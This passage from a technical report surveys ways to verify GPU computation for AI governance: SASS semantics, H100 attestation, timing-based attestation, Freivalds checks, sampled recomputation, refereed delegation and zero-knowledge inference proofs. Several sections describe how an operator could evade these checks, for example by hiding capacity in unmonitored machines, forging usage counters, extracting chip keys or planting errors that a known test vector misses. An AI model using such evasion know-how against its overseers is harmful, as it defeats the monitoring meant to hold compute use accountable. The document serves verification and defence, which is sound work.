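*The ROCetta Project* (Valpey, Carleton and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what a proof needs. It gives formal semantics for PTX that an SMT solver can use, and similar definitions for SASS on Pascal GPUs and parts of Maxwell and Volta. Pascal dates from 2016 and has no tensor cores. A separate tensor-core model by Valpey's group extends only to Ampere, so these models don't cover the chips on which companies now train their largest systems.

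### Why a proof about SASS could be simpler

Koska and colleagues suggest modelling SASS directly, which they point out would remove two problems they encountered with PTX. One is that it is hard to prove that a kernel never performs an undefined operation, because a proof about PTX has to allow for every rearrangement that ptxas might make. In a finished SASS program, the order of the instructions is fixed, and the hardware issues them in that order without speculative execution. One can therefore show that no run that has so far avoided undefined operations can perform one next.

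The other problem is values that appear out of thin air. Suppose x and y both start at 0, and thread 0 copies x to y while thread 1 copies y to x. Rules that only match reads with writes would permit both to end up as 42, because each thread could have read the 42 that the other wrote. NVIDIA's memory model for PTX has an axiom that forbids such cycles, but it applies only where a store truly depends on an earlier read, and ptxas may remove a dependency that is only apparent. For example, if a program multiplies a value it has read by 0 and stores the result, ptxas can store 0 directly. Koska and colleagues left the axiom out of their model because using it would require a proof that each dependency is real. No compiler comes after SASS, so tracing values from register to register could be enough to establish dependencies there.

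Several things are still missing before anyone can write such a proof for a modern kernel:

- the exact result of every instruction and modifier in the kernel, including the newest tensor-core instructions
- the time each instruction takes, and the meaning of every bit in the control code, for each chip
- rules for the order in which other threads may see a thread's memory accesses, which NVIDIA publishes for PTX but not for SASS
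- the conventions that connect the kernel to its caller, such as where the driver places the arguments

Researchers can measure many of these facts, but a model built from measurements may omit something that nobody thought to test. The documentation for *basalt*, for example, describes the bits that can hold the EXEMPT mark only as hints for reusing register values. A checker based on that description could confirm that a kernel waits long enough for all its registers and still miss a load that illegally passes a barrier. The ARM model used in the seL4 proof could also have been wrong, but its builders could check it against a manufacturer's manual, whereas a reverse-engineered model of SASS can be checked only against the chips that somebody has tested.

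### How open the other stacks are

| Route to the chip | Open or documented | Final step to machine code | Public account of the instruction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, through PTX | Triton, LLVM, the PTX manual | ptxas, closed | short descriptions |
| NVIDIA, through Tile IR | the specification, including a memory model | NVIDIA's assembler, closed | short descriptions |
| NVIDIA, through Mesa | the whole compiler | Mesa's compiler, open | reverse engineering and the open code |
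| AMD ROCm | the compiler and the main kernel libraries | LLVM, open | manuals and machine-readable encodings |
| Google TPU | the shared parts of XLA | TPU back end, closed | no full manual |
| AWS Trainium | the kernel language NKI | Neuron compiler, closed | descriptions of NKI's operations |

Tile IR is NVIDIA's newer intermediate language, in which programs specify operations on blocks of data instead of the work of individual threads. NVIDIA again says the purpose is to keep programs working when the hardware changes. Tile IR gives a proof a public definition to start from, but a closed assembler still produces the machine code. According to Koska and colleagues, Tile IR's memory model has no formal rule against out-of-thin-air values, only an informal assurance.

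NVIDIA's hardware doesn't strictly require ptxas. Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, includes a driver for NVIDIA GPUs whose open compiler generates machine code directly. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources* says that the developers don't use PTX directly but take hints about the hardware from the PTX manual. They had to learn much of the instruction set from outside NVIDIA. The driver implements graphics interfaces such as Vulkan, so it can't simply run a CUDA program.

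Google's XLA is open as far as the graph optimisations that Arora and colleagues verified. On an NVIDIA GPU, the code it generates then goes through PTX and ptxas. Google distributes the TPU back end only as a binary, so outsiders can't inspect the low-level emitters, where Google's engineers found the most bugs. Google itself could attempt to verify them. The proofs by Kothari and colleagues stop at Amazon's Neuron compiler, which is also closed.

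AMD is the most open of these vendors. LLVM compiles kernel code directly to machine code for AMD's GPUs. AMD publishes manuals for its instruction sets, and since 2024 it has released the instruction sets in a machine-readable format. The manuals explain the instructions in prose and pseudocode, so someone would still have to write a formal semantics, and LLVM's back end for these chips has no correctness proof. But a researcher who wanted to repeat the seL4 validation for a GPU kernel could start from AMD's own description of the machine code, whereas for NVIDIA hardware she would first have to reconstruct one.

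## Drivers, firmware and what a chip's attestation shows

A proof about a SASS program covers only the bytes in a file. It applies to what the GPU executes only if the driver loads exactly those bytes and launches them with the right arguments (claim C6), and the firmware leaves code and data unaltered (claim C7). Outsiders can't prove either claim at present, because much of the software involved is closed. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs offer weaker evidence in the form of an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the chip's loaded firmware by cryptographic hash.

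### How a correct kernel can give a wrong result

NVIDIA's user-mode driver runs as part of the application and prepares each launch. The kernel-mode driver runs as part of the operating system and controls the chip. The GPU System Processor (GSP), one of the small processors that run the firmware, initialises the chip and manages its resources on instructions from the kernel-mode driver.

To launch the softmax kernel on z, this software reserves memory for z and the result, and maps the kernel's addresses to physical memory. Then it loads the SASS and queues the launch command. When the kernel finishes, the GPU writes a value to an agreed place in memory, called a semaphore, so that whatever is waiting for the result can continue. A mistake in any of these steps can spoil the computation even if the SASS is correct.

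| Step | Possible fault | Where | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory mapping | the result's address leads to the memory that holds W | driver or firmware | the softmax is right but overwrites weights that the next request needs |
| Code loading | the launch points to an older kernel still in memory | driver | the GPU runs a different program |
| Arguments | the kernel receives the address of another tensor of the same shape | driver | a correct softmax of the wrong numbers |
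| Scheduling | the kernel starts before the matrix product has finished | driver or firmware | a softmax of partly outdated numbers |
| Command queue | the GPU executes a command twice | driver or firmware | no change to this softmax, but a training step would add the same update to the weights twice |

An attacker who controls the computer could cause such faults on purpose. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) assumes that such an attacker can change which kernel the GPU runs and with what parameters, or run a second kernel that accesses the first one's memory.

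### What outsiders can read

NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel-mode driver and its unified-memory driver, which moves data automatically between CPU and GPU. The user-mode driver, the CUDA runtime library and the firmware remain closed. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University have tried to reconstruct how these parts work together. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives a first account, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues), presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, gives a revised one.

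Gu and colleagues added code to the open drivers to record their communication with the GPU's processors. They observed the closed software indirectly, by loading modified libraries alongside it, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. Some basic facts remain unclear, including which processor produces the attestation report. NVIDIA's patents describe it as SEC2, while a talk at NVIDIA's conference identified it as the Foundation Security Processor. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security because users have to trust both processors.

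For claim C6, the more serious gap is the user-mode driver. It handles most of the work of moving data and launching kernels, so the open drivers show little of what happens during a launch. Even with a driver written independently of NVIDIA, the firmware would stay closed. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the open driver nova-core gives the chip the location of the firmware and its signatures, and the chip verifies the firmware and starts it. Intel has been more open with its TDX Module, the firmware that isolates protected virtual machines on its processors. In *From Benchmarks to Proofs*, Intel describes the module as open source and invites outside researchers to help verify it.

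### The firmware that NVIDIA has verified

NVIDIA has proved properties of some of its firmware using SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada. Programmers write contracts stating what each function requires and guarantees, and a tool tries to prove that the code satisfies them. AdaCore, which sells the tools, describes a trial that began in late 2018 in its case study *NVIDIA*. In three months, a small team converted nearly all of two firmware programs from C to SPARK. One was the root of trust for code on several other security processors, and the other resized protected regions of memory. NVIDIA's teams have since used SPARK for software that authenticates the GPU's firmware image, for code that runs when the chip starts, and for parts of an embedded operating system.

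Most of this work proves that code has no run-time errors, such as writing past the end of an array or overflowing an integer. An NVIDIA manager quoted in the case study says that about 70% of common security vulnerabilities can't occur in SPARK. For some critical parts, engineers also prove that the code does what its specification requires. C7 needs this second kind of proof. Suppose program 1 owns memory page 7, program 2 owns page 8, and a firmware function looks up the page for a given program. If the function returns page 8 for program 1, it stays within bounds and overflows nothing, so a proof that it has no run-time errors would succeed, but program 1 would write into program 2's memory. Only a contract requiring the page to belong to the program would expose the fault.

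The proofs also cover only part of the firmware. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) summarises a talk in which two NVIDIA engineers explained that the company uses SPARK for selected modules. Each NVIDIA chip has 10 to 40 control processors. When SPARK code calls a function written in C, the SPARK tool proves that the call meets the function's requirements, but engineers must test whether the function delivers the promised result. The compiler that translates SPARK into machine code remains in the trusted computing base.

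It is unclear who can inspect the proofs. AdaCore writes that NVIDIA demonstrates the absence of run-time errors to customers and regulators, and the manager in the case study mentions external auditors who look at the code. This suggests that access is by arrangement with NVIDIA, and anyone without it has to rely on the company's claims.

### Attestation on an H100, step by step

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100, and NVIDIA made it generally available for single GPUs with version 12.4 of CUDA. It is meant to let customers use a GPU in somebody else's data centre without trusting the operator. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory an AMD or Intel processor encrypts and shields from the rest of the computer, including its administrators. Before this virtual machine uses the GPU, it has to establish that the GPU is genuine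 and in an acceptable state. The process is roughly as follows:

1. *Reset.* The operator switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU. Firmware erases the memory and sets up a firewall that blocks outside access to most of the memory and control registers.
2. *Hardware root of trust.* The Foundation Security Processor starts from code in read-only memory. Each chip also has its own secret key, which NVIDIA burns into it during manufacture.
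3. *Secure boot.* The driver supplies the first piece of GSP firmware with a hash, a public key and a signature. The security processor checks the signature and starts this firmware, which then checks and loads the rest.
4. *Measured boot.* The GPU stores hashes of its firmware and of selected settings. Hashing its entire state would be impractical.
5. *Secure session.* The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
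6. *Signed report.* A program in the virtual machine, the verifier, requests the attestation report. It contains 64 records with hashes of the measured components, and the GPU signs it with a key derived from its built-in secret and its firmware measurements.
7. *Comparison.* The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference hashes for the reported versions of the driver and the VBIOS, which is firmware stored on the graphics card. If any hash differs from the permitted values, the check fails. Otherwise the user can declare the GPU ready, and it will accept CUDA programs.

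To check the signature in step 6, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's key back to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

Steps 3 and 4 address different risks. Secure boot blocks firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. But as Gu and colleagues point out, an old version with a known vulnerability may still have a valid signature. The measurements let the verifier recognise that version and reject it.

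Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how protected environments of this kind, called trusted execution environments or TEEs, can record several components in a single value. If m is the current value, c the next component, H a cryptographic hash function and ‖ means joining two strings, the new value is

H(m ‖ H(c))

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. Malicious software that loads late can add to the record, but it can't restore the earlier value.

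### Where the kernels are measured

The H100's attestation report covers firmware and configuration, not the customer's kernels. The verifier checks the report before the GPU accepts any CUDA program, so it can't contain a hash of the softmax kernel that arrives later. NVIDIA states that the driver encrypts and signs kernels before sending them to the GPU. This protects them from tampering on the way, but the signature only shows that a kernel came from the protected virtual machine, not that it is correct, since the driver signs faulty kernels too.

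The CPU measures the software that produces the workload. When the virtual machine starts, the CPU hashes its initial contents and can later sign a report containing the hash. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI services, connects this report to the GPU's attestation. The measured contents include a small program that runs first. It enforces a measured configuration file, fetches the GPU's attestation and adds the outcome to the CPU's signed report, so a remote user can check both chips together.

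Whether the measurement covers the SASS depends on how the developer packaged the program. If the measured contents include finished SASS for the right GPU, their hash covers those exact bytes. With torch.compile, the measurement covers PyTorch, Triton and ptxas but not the machine code they produce.

Settings such as environment variables and start-up arguments can have the same effect, because they can change what a program does without changing its files. For example, one of CUDA's environment variables makes the driver ignore a program's SASS and compile its PTX instead. If the measurement omits that variable, a user can't be sure which machine code ran. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design for private AI and, according to Gloria Z, emphasised incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities.

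### From a hash to a correct program

Attestation shows which bytes a machine loaded, but not whether they are correct or match source code that anyone has approved. A server running the version of XLA that contained the scatter bug could pass attestation, because the compiler's hash would match the version the operator had installed on purpose.

To connect a safety proof about source code to a running machine, we need four statements:

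- The machine loaded bytes with the hash h.
- Building the source S with certain tools gives bytes with the hash h.
- Those tools preserve the meaning of S.
- S satisfies the safety specification φ.

Attestation provides the first statement, a reproducible build the second, a verified compiler or translation validation the third, and the safety proof the fourth. Without the second, the bytes may come from a different program, and without the third, the compiler may have introduced an error. A proof about the machine code, like Necula's, would replace the last three statements.

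How far an outsider can get depends on the component:

| Software | Which chip's report covers it | Source public? | What a matching hash shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, Triton, the model's code | CPU | yes, but often not the model | the bytes come from the public source, if the build is reproducible |
| Kernel-mode driver | CPU | yes | the same |
| ptxas, cuBLAS, user-mode driver | CPU | no | the bytes match a copy that NVIDIA distributed |
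| GPU firmware | GPU | no | the bytes match a version that NVIDIA released |

Outsiders have nothing from which to rebuild the firmware or to compare with its binary, so NVIDIA's signature has to stand in for the second and third statements. NVIDIA writes and signs the firmware, publishes the reference hashes, certifies the chips' keys and decides which certificates to revoke. If the firmware contained a programming mistake, or a fault introduced on NVIDIA's own build server, the signature would still be valid and the measured hash would still match the reference hash.

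### Gaps in the protected channel

Even correct firmware has to receive the right commands, which pass through parts of the computer that the operator controls. Gu and colleagues examined how well an H100 in confidential mode protects these commands. In one test, acting as an attacker, they read all 4,194,304 positions in the range of addresses through which the host computer reaches the GPU's control registers. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the positions returned a value other than zero or an error code, compared with 1,042 positions (0.02%) in confidential mode. NVIDIA doesn't document these registers, so the team couldn't tell whether those 1,042 positions are dangerous.

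They also identified six paths by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Path | Finding |
|---|---|
| Commands from the driver to the GSP | The driver encrypts the commands but not most of the accompanying data. An attacker could change the queue's pointers and so reorder, repeat or omit commands. |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The time a transfer takes gives away something about its size. |
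| Reports of memory faults | The operator can see that a fault has occurred. |
| Unified memory | One command queue and its semaphores are unprotected, although a check on signed commands may stop an attacker from exploiting this. |
| Erasing memory | The operator can watch the process and tamper with the signal that it has finished. |
| CUDA programs | Unknown, because the software is closed. |

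The team reported its security findings to NVIDIA, and its recommendations included encrypting the accompanying data as well. Repeated or missing commands would be more troubling for a safety proof than the leaks, because they could change what the GPU does. However, these commands manage the chip's resources and do not launch kernels.

Kernels and their arguments take the last path in the table, which matters most for C6 and is the one outsiders know least about. Gu and colleagues saw the user-mode driver retrieve two sets of keys for this traffic, but they could only speculate about how it uses them. Their speculation is consistent with NVIDIA's statement that it encrypts and signs kernels, but they could not confirm it.

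### Attesting a kernel by timing it

Before NVIDIA offered confidential computing, Ivanov and colleagues designed an attestation method for the older A100 that does cover the user's kernel. Their system, SAGE, needs no secret key in the GPU. A verifier in a protected area of the CPU sends a random number to a small program on the GPU, and the program uses that number to compute a checksum over its own code. An altered program could still compute the right checksum by imitating the original, but this takes longer, so the verifier accepts only a correct checksum that arrives before a deadline.

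This works only if the genuine program leaves no time to spare. Ivanov and colleagues wrote it directly in SASS because their version ran far faster than the one ptxas produced from PTX. It took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. They set the deadline at 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 0.4964 seconds. When they added a single no-op instruction to the program's main loop, runs took at least 0.4966 seconds, missing the deadline by as little as 0.0002 seconds.

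Once the program has passed, it establishes a key with the verifier and launches the user's kernel itself. This added less than 5% to the running time of kernels that originally took more than about 14 milliseconds. The user's kernel has to occupy the whole GPU, or an attacker could run something else on the idle part.

An attacker might also run an altered program in one place and compute the checksum over an intact copy elsewhere. To detect this, the program has to modify its own instructions as it runs. The self-modifying version reached only 75% of the GPU's peak performance, which makes an attacker's extra instructions harder to notice. The team also did not prove that theirs is the fastest way to compute the checksum.

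SAGE reduces the need to trust the driver, but it still depends on the GPU's hardware and firmware working correctly. Ivanov and colleagues suggest using it alongside hardware attestation, so that an attacker would have to defeat both.

### What an inspector still could not see

Some proposals for governing AI would use attestation to check what developers do with their chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) lists what current GPUs lack for this purpose. The H100 has no tamper-proof log of its use, and anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its usage counters. Confidential mode doesn't solve the problem, because NVIDIA switches off the performance counters in that mode to stop them leaking secrets. Monfared and colleagues propose estimating how busy a GPU is by giving it computing tasks and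 timing its answers, though they describe the results as rough indicators rather than proofs.

Gloria Z wrote the assessment of TEEs during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which doesn't necessarily share its conclusions. Z is hopeful about the commercial side because companies already sell private AI services based on this hardware, so inspectors could build on checks that customers demand anyway. But a report covers only one virtual machine, and the operator could start a second one without any monitoring. If the operator hides 1% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, the hidden part performs 10¹⁷ operations per second. It would reach 10²⁴ operations, a threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI, in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

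Gloria Z considers the biggest problem to be that the hardware is hard to audit. Users can't check how a vendor designed and manufactured a chip, or who has had access to its keys. Anyone who can certify such keys could sign a valid report for a chip that doesn't exist. Someone with physical access to a chip might also extract its keys, which Gloria Z considers a realistic threat in a treaty between states. Monfared and colleagues report that researchers have already broken NVIDIA's confidential mode at low cost. States that distrust each other are also unlikely to rely only on vendors from one country. Open designs for security chips would let them examine more of the hardware, but they would still need to know that the factory had built the published design.

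## Checking results by recomputation instead of trusting the software

Attestation identifies the software on a machine but doesn't show that the software is correct. An alternative is to check a program's output against what its source specifies, treating everything in between as a black box. This requires neither the source code of ptxas nor a specification of SASS. A single check covers the compiler, libraries, driver, firmware and chip, but only for the run being checked.

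### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and in 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast way to check it. Suppose a GPU returns C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The checker picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C = AB, they are equal for every r.

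If C is wrong, some choices of r miss the error. In an example from *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026), A and B are the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Their product has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), but C has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 1).

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | no |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | yes |
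| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | yes |

One round misses an error with probability at most 1/2, whatever the matrices. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains why. If the entry of C in row j and column k is wrong, then for any choice of the other entries of r, at most one of the two values of rₖ makes both sides agree in row j. Ten independent rounds therefore miss the error with probability at most 1/1,024. As with Mirage's random tests, the checker chooses the random values, so the bound also holds for deterministic miscompilations.

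Each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, with about 2n² operations each time. For n = 8,192, a round takes about 4.0 × 10⁸ operations, compared with 2n³, or about 1.1 × 10¹², for the full product. By operation count, ten rounds should take 0.37% of the product's time. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured 2.5% on an H100 in float32, because memory access takes most of the time in such thin products. For n = 1,024, the ten rounds took 1.85 times as long as the product itself.

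As *Maverick* (2026) points out, the test saves no computation when B is a single column, because checking a matrix–vector product takes as much work as computing it. B usually has a single column when a server generates text for one user at a time. The checker also needs the matrices themselves, including the model's actual weights rather than a hash of them.

### What rounding does to the test

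In floating-point arithmetic, even a correct product usually fails an exact comparison, because A(Br) and Cr round differently. One solution is to convert the model to whole numbers and calculate in a finite field. This also lowers the probability of missing an error to 1/p if r can take any values in a field of p elements. The other solution is to accept differences between A(Br) and Cr that fall within a tolerance.

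To choose a tolerance, Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, measured the largest difference between A(Br) and Cr for correct products, relative to the largest entry of Cr. On a recent NVIDIA workstation GPU with n = 8,192, this difference was 0.00019 in float16, 0.0015 in bfloat16 and 0.0016 in an 8-bit format. They set the tolerance at three times this difference. In one float16 test, the tolerance was 0.0006, and flipping a single bit in a correct product raised the difference to 0.0020.

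Errors smaller than the test's tolerance can pass undetected. On an H200, Alpay and Başaran found that a wrong result could deviate by 0.1% of the output in float16 and 0.5% in the 8-bit format without being caught. *Kernel Contracts* changed single entries of correct products, with 40 trials for each error size. The test detected none of the errors at half the threshold and all of those at 1.5 times the threshold. Running more rounds hardly helps, because each round uses the same tolerance.

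The checker must also choose r after receiving C. Someone who knows r in advance can add any error E for which Er = 0. Alpay and Başaran corrupted a product by 50% this way, and it passed the check. They fixed this by deriving r from a cryptographic hash of C, so that changing C also changes r. The same corruption then produced a difference of 0.64.

Operations other than matrix products need checks of their own. For an operation that adds values into chosen positions of an array, Alpay and Başaran compare randomly weighted sums of the input and output. A similar check would have exposed Google's scatter bug, in which XLA wrote v to position 261 as well as position 5. With random weights wₖ, a correct output satisfies

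Σₖ wₖ · out[k] = Σₖ wₖ · x[k] + w₅ · (v − x[5])

With the faulty output, the left side is wrong by w₂₆₁ · (v − x[261]), which is almost never zero unless x[261] already equalled v. Whoever writes this check needs to know what a scatter should do, but not how XLA compiles it.

### Re-running a random sample

A more general method is to run part of the work again. The operator first publishes a hash of the result of every step, which commits it to those results before it knows which ones the checker will pick. The checker then repeats k steps chosen at random. If a share f of all steps is wrong, the probability of catching at least one is

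1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of steps are wrong, checking 300 random samples catches at least one wrong step with a probability of about 95%. If only 0.1% are wrong, the probability falls to 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 samples. The total number of steps doesn't matter, so checking a large data centre needs no more samples than checking a small one. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* bases its proposal for monitoring AI treaties on this property.

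Recomputing a random sample of steps works well for catching violations that must be repeated often to be useful to the violator, such as a secret training run. It is poor at finding a single serious error. If one step in a million is wrong, checking 300 steps has only a 0.03% chance of finding it. That one error can still matter, because a wrong update to a model's weights affects every later step of its training.

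The formula also assumes that repeating a wrong step always reveals the error. If repeating it reveals the error only with probability d, the chance of catching at least one error is 1 − (1 − fd)ᵏ. The 95% then falls to 78% for d = 1/2, and for d = 0 the check catches no errors however many steps are sampled.

A checker can also sample parts of a single run of a model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to all the intermediate values of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples whole sections of a model, and notes that even checking all of them doesn't prove how much computation physically took place, because the operator may have run something else as well.

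### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

In refereed delegation, a client gives the same job to two or more companies and gets the correct result if at least one of them is honest. If their results match, the client accepts them. If not, a referee with little computing power, who may be the client, finds the first operation on which they disagree. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted this idea to neural networks. Suppose two companies each train a model for 8,000 steps and end up with different weights:

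1. Both send hashes of the model's state at every 400th step. The hashes match at step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200.
2. Both repeat those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20th. The hashes match at step 5,000 and differ at step 5,020. They repeat these 20 steps, and the first difference appears at step 5,013.
3. For that step, both send hashes describing each operator of the computation graph with its inputs and outputs, including the calculation of gradients. The referee looks for the first operator whose hashes differ.
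4. If the companies disagree about the operator's place in the graph or its inputs, the referee consults the client's specification and the earlier hashes. If only the outputs differ, the referee runs this one operator.

Each company repeats 420 steps, about 5% of the training. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

This works only if honest companies get identical bits. If their GPUs add the same numbers in different orders, rounding can make the hashes differ. The referee then blames whichever company's order differs from the referee's, even though nobody cheated. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library in which different threads compute different entries of a matrix product but add the terms of each entry in a fixed order.

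On an A100, RepOps made a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 58% slower at generating answers and 67% slower in training. For fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, the overhead was 126%, so two companies that each did the run would together need about 4.5 times the computing time of one ordinary run. RepOps supports only float32 on a single GPU, whereas companies train large models in lower precision on thousands of GPUs.

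### Proofs that anyone can check

A cryptographic proof removes the need for a second company. The prover expresses the program as equations over a finite field and shows that it knows intermediate values satisfying all of them. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about private data such as the model's weights.

Many of these systems rely on the *sumcheck* protocol, which checks a long sum without adding up its terms. For example, g(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b has the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 when a and b are each 0 or 1, and the prover claims that these values sum to 10.

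1. The prover sends s(a) = g(a, 0) + g(a, 1) = 3 + 4a. The verifier confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 3 + 7 = 10, then picks a random value, say a = 5, for which s(5) = 23.
2. The prover sends t(b) = g(5, b) = 11 + b. The verifier confirms that t(0) + t(1) = 11 + 12 = 23, then picks b = 2, for which t(2) = 13.
3. The verifier confirms that g(5, 2) = 1 + 10 + 2 = 13.

A prover who claimed a sum of 11 would need a different first formula, such as 3 + 5a. This formula agrees with the true one only at a = 0, so a random value from a large field almost always exposes the difference by the last step. Each round halves the number of terms left to sum, so 2ⁿ terms take n rounds. In a real proof, the prover has committed to the data behind g in advance and proves g's value at the final point.

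The main obstacle is the work of producing such proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects developers' figures for how much work this takes. The table combines some of them with figures from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) for Solberg's own system and for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. The systems use different hardware, number formats and levels of security, so their times are only roughly comparable.

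| System | What it proves | Proving time or speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | one A100 |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model | 92.5 seconds | one RTX PRO 6000 |
| FlashProve | 1,024-token texts through a 400-billion-parameter model that uses 16 billion per token | about 111 tokens per second | one H100 |
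| VeriLoRA | one step of fine-tuning a small add-on to a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds | one A100 |
| zkLLMPoT | that a trained 13-billion-parameter model reaches a claimed objective value on the auditor's inputs | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | one A100 |

Arun and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that proving a computation took at least 10,000 times as much computing as running it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in Solberg's own software. Proofs of training still have a much higher overhead, with VeriLoRA taking about 1,000 times as long as the step it proves. At that rate, proving every step of a month of fine-tuning would take more than 80 years on the same hardware. zkLLMPoT avoids this by testing the finished model instead of its training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that its figure is a sum of benchmarks for separate operators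 on artificial data, not a measurement of a complete audit.

Sable's low overhead comes with restrictions. It isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Its proofs also cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and allows exactly one output for each input. Correct outputs must therefore match exactly, but the company must serve this version to its customers. Its most likely next token matches that of the ordinary 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions.

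The equations can contain mistakes too. In a field of 7 elements, 3 + 6 = 2, so an equation may hold there but fail for ordinary whole numbers. This resembles the wrap-around that caused Google's scatter bug, except that a dishonest prover could exploit it. Solberg therefore proves that no value in Sable's equations can grow large enough to wrap around. For FlashProve, Anthropic proved the protocol correct in Lean but only tested the programs that implement it.

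The trusted computing base no longer includes the prover's GPU, driver or compiler, but a user still has to trust the equations, the cryptographic assumptions, the verifier, and the computer the verifier runs on. If ptxas miscompiled one of the prover's kernels, the verifier would probably reject the resulting proof. For Sable, one CPU core takes 19 seconds to check a proof.

### When a second run repeats the same mistake

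Re-execution offers much less protection against compiler bugs. If the checker uses the same GPU model and software as the operator, a deterministic miscompilation produces the same wrong bits both times. Here d = 0, so no number of samples helps. Alpay and Başaran inserted a deterministic fault into an attention kernel. Repeated runs agreed perfectly, but their output differed from the result given by the definition of attention by 0.22, compared with 0.002 for a correct kernel.

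Verde has the same weakness. Two honest companies that share a faulty compiler return the same wrong result, so the referee has no dispute to examine. RepOps fixes the order of additions in its source, but its kernels are written in CUDA and still pass through NVIDIA's compilers.

The second run should therefore use different software and, where possible, a different manufacturer's chip. Alpay and Başaran used a CPU to check a float16 product computed on a GPU, and the product passed easily. Comparing whole models across chips is harder because rounding differences accumulate. A loose tolerance hides small deviations, while an exact comparison requires the second machine to reproduce the first one's arithmetic.

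Cankaya favours imitating the original computation in software. The operator would record the GPU type, software versions, division of the model among chips and batch size, and the checker would reproduce the order of additions. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a 4-billion-parameter model with an emulator that isn't yet optimised for speed. The emulator needs an accurate model of tensor-core arithmetic, which NVIDIA doesn't document. If its author mistakes a fault in NVIDIA's hardware or libraries for intended behaviour and copies it, the emulator's results may also match the faulty original.

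All these checks happen after the computation. A service can hold back an answer until the check is complete, but a forbidden training run will already have produced its model by the time it is checked. Checking can then only deter such runs, and only if the operator expects detection to have consequences.

### Faults in the silicon

Recomputation can find errors that no compiler proof covers. One example is *silent data corruption*, in which a chip calculates wrongly without reporting an error, violating claim C8. Alpay and Başaran cite studies that found this in about one in a thousand processor cores in large data centres.

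Such faults occur in large training runs. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 attributed 6 of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption on GPUs. That count includes only the cases engineers noticed. In 2025, Jeffrey Ma and colleagues compared training on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of such faults. The errors in individual calculations were mostly small, but the models could still end up with different weights, and in some cases the training loss jumped.

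Healthy chips seem to be very reliable. Alpay and Başaran ran an RTX 5090 at full load for 14 minutes, with abrupt changes in power, and found no errors in the 139,264 matrix products they checked. If errors occur independently, the error rate on that card is below about 2 in 100,000 products, with 95% confidence. This result is little evidence about the rare defective chips that cause most of the problems.

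For these faults, the second run can use the same software as long as it uses another chip, because the defective chip could produce the same error again. Alpay and Başaran found that two cards of the same model gave identical bits for every deterministic kernel they compared, and that flipping one bit on one card made the outputs differ.

### Watching the network instead of the chip

Cankaya's proposal, a working draft for MIRI, addresses a treaty between states that don't trust each other's chips. It divides a data centre into groups of servers that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. The inspecting state installs simple devices, called network taps, on those cables. The system then works as follows:

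1. Each tap hashes all the traffic it sees and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A fibre splitter gives the operator the same signal, so the operator can confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
2. The operator keeps the original data and a record of which computation produced it.
3. The inspectors later pick hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
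4. At least three computer systems, trusted by the operator, the inspectors and a third party respectively, repeat the computation. They release a result only if they agree.

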